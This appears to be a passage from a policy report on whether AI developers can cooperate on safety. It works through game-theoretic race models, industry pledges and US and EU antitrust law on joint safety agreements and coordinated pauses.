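A one-point change in any of the four payoffs would lower the chance that A needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

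| Factor | Payoff to A | Helpful change | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared gains** (both keep the agreement) | 4 | Up to 5 | Customers pay more for models that meet the common standard |
| **Exposure** (A alone keeps it) | 0 | Up to 1 | A learns of the breach quickly and loses less ground |
| **Advantage from breaking** (A alone breaks it) | 3 | Down to 2 | A regulator fines the company that cheated |
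| **Shared losses** (both break it) | 2 | Down to 1 | An accident at either company brings strict rules for both |

In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough, so somebody has to change the payoffs first.

These factors affect each other. A company just behind its rival can gain a lot by cutting corners, and the rival knows this and trusts it less. Askell and colleagues therefore expect cooperation to be harder in close races. They also expect it to be harder when companies disagree about the danger. A company that thinks the risk is small has less to fear if everyone cuts corners, so its more cautious competitors have reason to doubt its promises.

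The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how much beliefs about risk can matter. Two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 points. Two who always choose unsafe development would each get 68, but each runs a risk of losing everything. A 10% risk lowers their expected score to 61.2, so both would still rather race, but a 20% risk lowers it to 54.4, and both would rather be careful. Their preference switches at about 13%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because that ignores the dangers of racing.

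Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks developers already have good reasons to move at a safe pace, while Amodei fears a disaster within a year, so they may see the same market as different games. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices, suggests that the company most likely to break an agreement is probably the one that is behind.

### How the end of a race undermines agreement

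Companies usually deal with each other more than once, so a company that cheats may lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again.

Let *δ* be the weight a company gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Keeping the agreement brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*) in total. Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good when

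*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a company gains today by cheating. When that gain is small, a company can care very little about the future and still keep the agreement. For example, if a lone cheat got only 3.2 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to (3.2 − 3) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 0.09.

Slow detection raises both thresholds. If a breach takes two rounds to detect, the developer that cheats gets the higher payoff twice. A promise to delay a product then needs a weight of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and a promise to pass on an attacker's network address needs about 0.30. Verification is therefore much more important for the promise to delay a product.

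Agreement is even harder to sustain when companies expect the race to end. If both companies know which round is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both cheat in that round. In the round before it, they therefore have no future cooperation to protect, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When companies don't know when the race will end, the weight they give the next round depends partly on how likely it is to happen. Suppose a company values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but sees a 50% chance that someone will win the race for good before then. It gives next year a weight of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), which is slightly too low for the costly agreement but easily enough for the cheap one.

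In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered it speculative that the AI race would have a definite finish. They thought companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in many industries, but warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. Such rapid progress looks less remote now that the three leading developers all publish thresholds for AI that automates AI research.

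Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is pessimistic about any cooperation that relies on repeated interaction. Such cooperation requires patient players, a game without a fixed end and actions that everyone can observe, and he argues that AI development lacks these conditions. This is a good argument against relying on goodwill for a slowdown, but it is too sweeping for safety agreements in general. An agreement can survive considerable impatience and secrecy if developers give up little by keeping it.

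Even costly agreements may sometimes be feasible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safer pace without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research and more patience make restraint easier to sustain.

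The model's weak point is its assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms. The break-in at Hugging Face did not end any company's profits. A company that expects to survive the harm it causes has much less reason for restraint than the firms in the model.

### When openness makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives companies a reason to be cautious about how much they tell each other, even if trust and verification help. In its model, teams that know how capable they and their rivals are can be more likely to cause a disaster.

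The model describes a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

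The authors' formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, large differences in capability (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Milder rivals, small differences in capability (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 50% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 78% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to take risks to compete. Once it learns that it is weak, it cuts safety to stay in the race. When every team knows everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front, while a leader with a large advantage can be careful. In both examples, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. But only in the first is it riskier for teams to know everyone's capability than to know just their own, so the result does not mean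 that every disclosure increases the risk.

The model also leaves out most of what a safety agreement is for. Its teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do or make promises. It assumes that there is one winner and that safety always slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

Letting firms respond to each other restores much, but not all, of the case for openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster. But faster detection also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in detection can therefore make an early stop harder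 to sustain, and only a larger improvement makes it easier again.

It seems sensible to separate information about compliance from information about progress. An embedded evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had observed its 14-day waiting period without revealing what the new model could do. OpenAI and Anthropic took a greater risk by publishing their loss curves, but this may have been worthwhile because companies can't agree on a limit without a way to measure progress. Askell and colleagues suggest increasing openness gradually, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one stage.

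Sharing the discoveries themselves would instead reduce the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and finds that removing the contest between them closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating. If every lab published its findings at once, all would have the same knowledge and none could gain a lead by hurrying, so labs in the model slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real developers are unlikely to try this, because investors have paid for those discoveries and publication would also make them available to criminals.

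### The risks of working together

The payoff tables show what a company loses by keeping an agreement. They don't show what it might give away while cooperating. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this problem for countries such as the United States and China. They compare four areas of safety work by four risks:

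- the work may make AI more capable everywhere,
- it may help the rival more than oneself,
- it may expose other sensitive information, and
- it may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

| Area of work | More capable AI everywhere | Greater help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** (shared rules and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
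| **Verification** (ways to check claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Competing developers can agree on protocols because these mostly contain what everyone already knows. They can agree on verification because they can decide in advance what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries could fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a set resolution. Agreeing on evaluations is riskier because testing techniques can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" makes it better at many tasks.

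Most of this also applies to companies. The risk of helping a rival more than oneself is, if anything, more direct for them, since a borrowed technique can appear in a competing product within months. Sharing a safety method that also makes a model more useful carries the same risk. But while countries worry about exposing power grids and weapons research, companies worry about exposing unreleased models, customer data and the design of their defenses.

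Deliberate sabotage is a smaller concern between American companies, which can sue each other and share a government that can punish them. They can also sign enforceable contracts or pay a neutral evaluator to hold information that neither wants the other to see. Countries have fewer such options. But a company must consider whether a joint project is lawful and whether its records could help somebody sue it.

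These four risks are a poor guide to the hardest agreements, because they cover whether an agreement is safe to discuss but not how much a developer would give up by keeping it. A promise to stop training would reveal no techniques, expose few secrets and give a rival nothing to sabotage, so it would look very safe on this test. But it would also require a frontier developer to give up more than any other promise would.

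People at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities. It identifies "areas of mutual interest" where safety work gives little competitive advantage, and compares them to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. One example is carefully defined risk thresholds. The leading developers have adopted similar thresholds for biological weapons, but they disagree about what a company must do after crossing a threshold for automated research. Obeying a threshold is a larger commitment than defining one because it may delay a product.

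### Why an agreement on threats came early

An informal study from early 2024 rated how risky it would be for AI companies to collaborate on nine safety practices. Its summary listed cybersecurity, model evaluations, and techniques for making AI behave as intended among the riskier practices, and outside audits and incident reports among the less risky ones. Yet in March 2025 the leading developers signed an agreement to share information about threats, about a year and a half before six companies agreed to outside audits.

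The ratings are less clear than they appear in the summary. In the study's table, information security has a low potential downside but is hard to implement because it involves sensitive information. Incident reporting has a high potential downside because a report might alert rivals to a new capability. The study presents all of these ratings as subjective judgments, so the reasons it gives are more useful than the scores.

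Those reasons help explain the order of events. Cybersecurity includes both a company's defenses, which are sensitive, and reports about attackers, which are easy to share. The agreement lets members share the reports without disclosing their defenses or any dangerous new capabilities.

The study also observed that security professionals publish general advice openly and share details in small, closed groups. The Frontier Model Forum, with six members and confidential channels, was already such a group.

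Companies can discuss good auditing practice at little risk because the methods are widely known. Being audited is riskier, since an auditor may find something that delays a release, embarrasses the board or helps a plaintiff. The study judged only the risk of collaborating, not how much a company would have to change afterwards.

### Pledges on children, elections and labels

Companies have also found it easy to sign joint pledges against uses of AI that almost nobody defends. In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, adopted child-safety principles from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to keep sexual images of children out of their training data, test whether their models could produce such images, and publish their progress.

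A company gains very little by breaking that pledge, since the images are illegal and a scandal would be ruinous. The pledge depends more on this lack of incentive than on inspection, because outsiders can hardly check compliance. A researcher who tested a model by trying to make such images might be committing a crime.

Two months earlier, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, had signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to work on detecting and labelling faked recordings and images of candidates, but did not promise to ban them. The commitments ran only through 2024. The fixed end date was not a serious flaw here because a company had little to gain by cheating in the final weeks, when journalists and governments were watching most closely. It would be one in an agreement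 that required companies to give up more.

Each developer gains when its rivals label AI-generated content using the same standard, because a label is more useful if other companies' software can read it. Bucknall and colleagues describe two labelling methods: a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content itself, and a signed record of the content's origin attached to the file. The main standard for such records comes from a coalition called C2PA, which Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

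Labeling AI content loses developers more business when customers want to hide that they used AI. In an OpenAI survey reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2024, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival product did not. A developer that marked its text alone could therefore lose customers to rivals, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A legal duty to mark AI content, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, reduces the advantage of leaving text unmarked.

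Rules against misuse can have the same problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which two developers negotiate a joint standard on identity checks and other safeguards. Each would do best by quietly relaxing its own checks while the other stayed strict. The lax developer would win the strict one's risky but lucrative customers, and the strict one would still block many criminals. Real developers face a similar temptation with trusted access, which may help explain why they have no common rule on whom to admit.

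### The topics compared

Outside pressure can make up for weak trust. Askell and colleagues compare two self-regulation schemes, one run by American chemical companies and one by nuclear power companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

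The table below compares the topics on which AI developers have agreed or might agree. The ratings are rough judgments. "Cost" means what a typical frontier developer gives up by complying, and "pressure" means pressure from governments, customers and the public to comply.

| Topic | Cost | Can rivals check? | Pressure | Agreement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks and jailbreaks** | Low | Barely | Moderate | Signed sharing agreement with secret terms |
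| **Distillation** | Low, and it protects sales | Partly | High | Sharing among three companies |
| **Child safety** | Low | Barely | High | Joint pledge |
| **Election deception** | Low | Partly | High in 2024 | Joint pledge for one year |
| **Content labels** | Low for images, higher for text | Mostly | High | Shared technical standard |
| **Risk policies** | Low until a model nears a threshold, then high | The text, but not much of the conduct | High, with some laws | Joint pledge and similar policies |
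| **Trusted access** | Moderate | Partly | High | Separate policies, plus a voluntary government review |
| **Withholding open weights** | High for open developers | Easily | Mixed | None |
| **Mutual tests of released models** | Low to moderate | Easily | Moderate | One exercise in 2025 |
| **Mutual tests of unreleased models** | High | Partly | Low | None |
| **Outside audits** | Moderate | Only if published | High | White House Accord, without penalties |
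| **Common standards body** | Moderate to high | Depends on its rules | Moderate | A plan by three companies |
| **Pacing** | Very high | Barely, so far | Mixed | Public support and separate delays |

Agreement seems to depend more on how much a rule would hurt each company's business than on whether outsiders can verify compliance. Developers have no common rule on releasing model weights, even though anyone can see when weights are released, because such a rule would hurt some companies much more than others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to share what they know about attacks, although nobody outside the Forum can tell whether they do.

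Some cases fit this pattern poorly. Mutual testing of released models takes fairly few resources and is easy to check, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done it once, but they have no known agreement to repeat it. Legal caution, a personal quarrel or lack of time could explain this just as well as any of the five factors.

The theory can explain the Seoul commitments of 2024, which look like the opposite exception because 16 companies promised at once to halt development in some circumstances. Signing required little of them while the thresholds seemed distant, even though complying might one day be very expensive. When models did approach the thresholds, Anthropic replaced its promise to halt with a weaker one, as the theory would predict.

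Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is harder to explain. The company asked for nothing in return, which earns the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff tables may omit things that matter to the company, such as its employees' wishes, its standing with lawmakers or its leaders' own fear of a disaster. The delay may also have set the company back less than it seemed to, since smaller-scale research continued throughout.

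## Does competition law allow these agreements?

American antitrust law probably allows AI developers to share threat reports and write common test standards. An agreement to withhold a class of model would be much riskier legally, and a joint pause riskier still. No court appears to have ruled on any such agreement between AI developers. The companies' lawyers have good reason to object to a signed agreement to slow development, but the law is a weaker explanation for why developers haven't agreed on other topics.

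### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement. The companies can't defend it by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good.

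Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can reply that it makes their products better or cheaper. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, argues that the choice between these two approaches would decide the outcome for an agreement to slow AI.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals do the same, so parallel policies carry little risk. But competitors who assure each other that they will all act in a certain way may have made an agreement, even without a signed contract.

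The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win damages receive three times what they lost. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

### Two precedents

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution-control equipment for cars. The carmakers had presented their joint program as an effort against smog, and they shared patents free of charge. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install new equipment before a common date, so a company with a better device could not win customers by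 offering it first.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled later that year, accepting a court order against such agreements. Because there was no trial, the case set no binding rule. It also differs importantly from a joint AI pause, because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety improvement, while AI developers would delay the dangerous product. But the case shows that a worthy purpose does not protect a joint program from prosecution. If AI developers set a common safety standard by agreeing that nobody would adopt stricter monitoring until everyone did, they would be doing much what the carmakers allegedly did.

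The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. As Felstead recounts, the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

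This is a serious problem for AI developers even if a court judges their agreement by its effects, because the court would look for benefits to competition, and preventing a disaster may not count as one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. That is possible, but a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. No court has said how large a danger would have to be to justify leniency.

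### Four agreements, from least to most risky

The table applies these rules to four agreements that AI developers have made or might make. The judgments are estimates, because so much depends on the details.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | Main legal danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threat reports** | Judged by its effects, and probably lawful | Reports that reveal prices, customers or launch plans | Share only technical details, through a neutral body |
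| **Common test standards** | Judged by its effects, and usually lawful | Standards that shut out competitors | Open membership, with each company free to exceed the standard |
| **Refusing to release a class of model** | Uncertain, with some risk of outright condemnation | A joint limit on what customers can buy | Publish common test results and let each company decide alone |
| **Joint pause** | Serious risk of outright condemnation | A joint limit on output and innovation | A pause that the law requires |

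Threat reports are the easiest to justify under competition law because a description of an attacker is of little use for fixing prices. The legal risk rises when a report concerns a company's own unreleased model. Felstead points out that access to such a model might let a competitor infer commercially sensitive information. A warning that mentions a launch date would be riskier still.

Common tests can help competition by letting customers compare products, but they become a legal problem when they keep products off the market for no good reason. If large customers bought only models certified by SAFA, the planned standards body, a test that no open model could pass might exclude Meta and many smaller developers. A court would then ask whether the test measured a real danger and whether those developers had a say in writing it.

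Agreeing on how to test models is also different from agreeing on what to do with the results. Suppose the three companies agreed never to release the weights of any model that could carry out a whole cyberattack without help. Customers would lose a product that one of them might otherwise have offered. The companies could compare their rule to product safety standards, and a narrow rule tied to a measurable danger would be easier to defend than a ban on all open models. But they would still have to overcome the 1978 ruling. An agreement to refuse the same customers would carry a similar risk, because courts treat some joint boycotts as illegal outright.

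A joint pause is the hardest agreement to defend because its purpose is to have competitors produce less for a time. Felstead considers a signed contract between the developers the most legally dangerous design for a coordinated pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are more defensible, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. That promise could raise the same problem, since the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

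To trust a pause, companies need clear commitments, notices to each other, inspections and penalties. Felstead observes that each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but no company could rely on it.

The companies might cite a 1984 case about college football, in which the Supreme Court declined to treat the teams' agreement as automatically illegal because teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. Developers could argue that safe AI likewise requires joint limits. However, they already sell AI without such limits, and the football teams still lost after the Court examined their agreement's effects.

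### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. A court must judge a qualifying research contract by its effects, and companies that notify the government of their project before any lawsuit can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, they would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover developers who jointly design safety tests or exchange technical benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause.

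The same act protects bodies that develop standards. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part. SAFA would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give smaller developers a voice.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't bind a later administration, a state or a private plaintiff. A refusal to answer could leave the companies more worried than before.

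The most useful document on sharing threat reports is a 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the agencies' view that antitrust law is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that such information is usually very technical and unlike prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on release dates, capabilities or the pace of development.

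Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. That description fits a report about hackers who steal model weights, but probably not a warning that a model can help design a virus. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and then relied on short extensions, so it is an unreliable basis for long-term cooperation.

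In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000, without replacing them. The guidelines described "safety zones" that the agencies would normally leave alone, including one for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that frontier developers would have qualified, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge collaborations outside the zones.

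On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Until they finish, they advise companies to consult the statutes and past cases, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Another research group, CEI, responded to the inquiry by asking for specific guidance on AI safety and security. The agencies do not appear to have issued any by early December.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president a way to protect a broader agreement. It allows him to approve voluntary agreements that help national defense, and gives the participating companies a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further study. The main obstacle is political, since President Trump opposes a slowdown.

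Developers avoid most of the antitrust risk if a law requires them to pause, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. They may also campaign together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Amodei's November proposal for a legal waiting period is therefore much safer for Anthropic than a private agreement with OpenAI to wait the same number of days.

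### The European Union

The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its treaty contains an explicit exception. An agreement qualifies if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects, but it generally doesn't cover projects between large competitors, and it doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

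In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for conduct similar to that in the 1969 case. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had the technology to do so. Like the Justice Department before it, the Commission treated competition to be safer or cleaner than the legal minimum as something the law protects. A joint AI pause would need a strong case under the exception, and American approval would not protect it in Europe.

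### The dispute of autumn 2026

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should help developers discuss safety with each other. He said the government did not have to take part in these discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

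OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Altman said the company would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared its talks with Anthropic and Google to safety cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal.

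The two companies may both be right, because they seem to have been describing different kinds of cooperation. Discussing safety practices, as airlines do when they share accident reports, probably needs no waiver. Agreeing to limit development might need one, because it would be more like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes.

Officials were more willing to discuss guidance than an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting" and that nobody had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

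The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. He doesn't oppose all guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. He said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

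Some critics doubted the companies' honesty. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that developers are losing money on the race and could spend less if they all agreed to slow down. It also compared Amodei's plan for outside checks to the published prices that railroad cartels once used to catch members offering secret discounts.

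The comparison with railroads raises a real difficulty, because verification makes any agreement between competitors easier to keep, whether its purpose is to prevent a disaster or to raise prices. A slowdown could also hurt customers by delaying price cuts like those on Anthropic's restricted models, which became much cheaper between April and the autumn. But the argument about motives is weaker, because a company can save money by slowing down and still be right about the danger. Regulators could also limit a waiver to particular safety measures, so that the companies still compete on price.

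Congress has considered a much smaller exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, covers sharing information about frontier model risks, which Claims Journal describes as loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. The bill would give the Frontier Model Forum's members more certainty but would not clearly authorize them to pause.

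The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and its progress is unclear. Claims Journal reported on September 15 that senators had folded it into the annual defense bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations.

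### A lawsuit without a signed agreement

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They are suing on behalf of subscribers across the country and want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

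*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' support as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

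The case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, but agreeing with an opinion is different from promising to act on it. No developer is known to have promised another that it would delay a model. The companies' later delays also differed in length and terms, which suggests that they decided separately. But the plaintiffs may argue that Lehane's weeks of private talks produced something more definite. If a judge let the case proceed, they could demand internal documents.

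Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers must now consider that a public request for permission may be used as evidence against the company. This gives a cautious company a reason to say less about a joint safety plan, even though public scrutiny is one of the better protections against a real cartel.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

If antitrust law were the main obstacle, developers would cooperate readily where the law is fairly clear. They have cooperated on threat reports, though the long preparation suggests that legal caution slowed them.

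Legal risk is a less convincing explanation in other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably repeat their 2025 tests of each other's released models without much legal risk, but they do not appear to have done so. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the companies left unreleased models out of the 2025 tests. Fear of losing trade secrets would explain it equally well. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a company from publishing how it protects its weights or from keeping its own promise to halt. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition, not because its lawyers thought the promise was illegal.

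Developers were also slow to use the official channels. Woodward's remark that no company had requested a meeting came five days after Amodei asked for a waiver and more than three months after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. By October 7, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That was apparently more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

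AI companies have taken large legal risks when doing so helped their business. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had copied pirated books. A company that won't take a much smaller legal risk for safety probably gives safety a lower priority than its business. The comparison isn't exact, because antitrust violations can be crimes and a court could forbid the cooperation altogether.

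The International Center for Law & Economics, by contrast, told the agencies' inquiry that the main harm from legal uncertainty is that companies narrow, delay or abandon projects before anyone hears of them. This may well have happened in AI. But a lack of visible projects could also mean that companies did not want to cooperate, so it doesn't show whether legal uncertainty is the cause.

The legal risk of a signed pause is serious enough to stop a willing company. For most other agreements, the risk seems to be one that companies will accept if they want the agreement enough. A developer could test the risk of a pause by drafting a short one with a clear trigger, an independent auditor and a fixed end, and asking the Justice Department to review it. If the department threatened to sue, the developer would have good evidence that the law was an obstacle. No developer appears to have announced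 such a request.

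## Does agreement on easier topics build trust for harder ones?

Working together on easier topics has probably helped AI developers only a little with harder ones. They reuse the contacts, legal arrangements and technical channels it gave them for similar work, but there is little sign that they now trust each other to keep promises that are harder to keep. In experiments, small steps can lead to larger ones when nobody gains by cheating. In industries where companies do gain by cheating, agreements have become more demanding mainly when somebody could punish a company for breaking them.

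### The case for starting small

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce tension without trusting each other first. One side would announce a concession, invite the other to respond, and carry out the concession on schedule without waiting for a promise. The concession had to be visible enough for the rival to confirm and small enough to do no serious harm if exploited. If the rival responded in kind, the next concession could be larger.

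People who think easier agreements build trust for harder ones often cite the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union made friendly gestures in return, and the two countries signed the treaty in August. But their fear after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October explains the treaty about as well as the exchange of gestures does.

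AI developers made two exchanges in 2026 that resemble those Osgood described. Amodei and Altman promised on the same day to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did. Anthropic's six-week training delay fits the pattern less well, because competitors can't confirm it.

In papers from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson worked out the logic of starting small. In his model, each of two partners knows whether it would rather cooperate or cheat, but not which the other prefers. They begin with little at stake and raise the stakes over time. A partner that means to cheat has a reason to do so early, before the other does, so bad partnerships tend to end while the losses are small.

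Suppose company A thinks there is a 50% chance that company B will cheat on a joint project. A gains 10 if B keeps its word and loses 20 if B cheats. A's expected gain from starting at full size is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so A refuses. In a trial at a tenth of the size, A would lose only 2 if B cheated, and would then stop. If B kept its word, A would gain 1 from the trial and 10 from the full project. The expected gain from both stages is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, so A should accept the trial.

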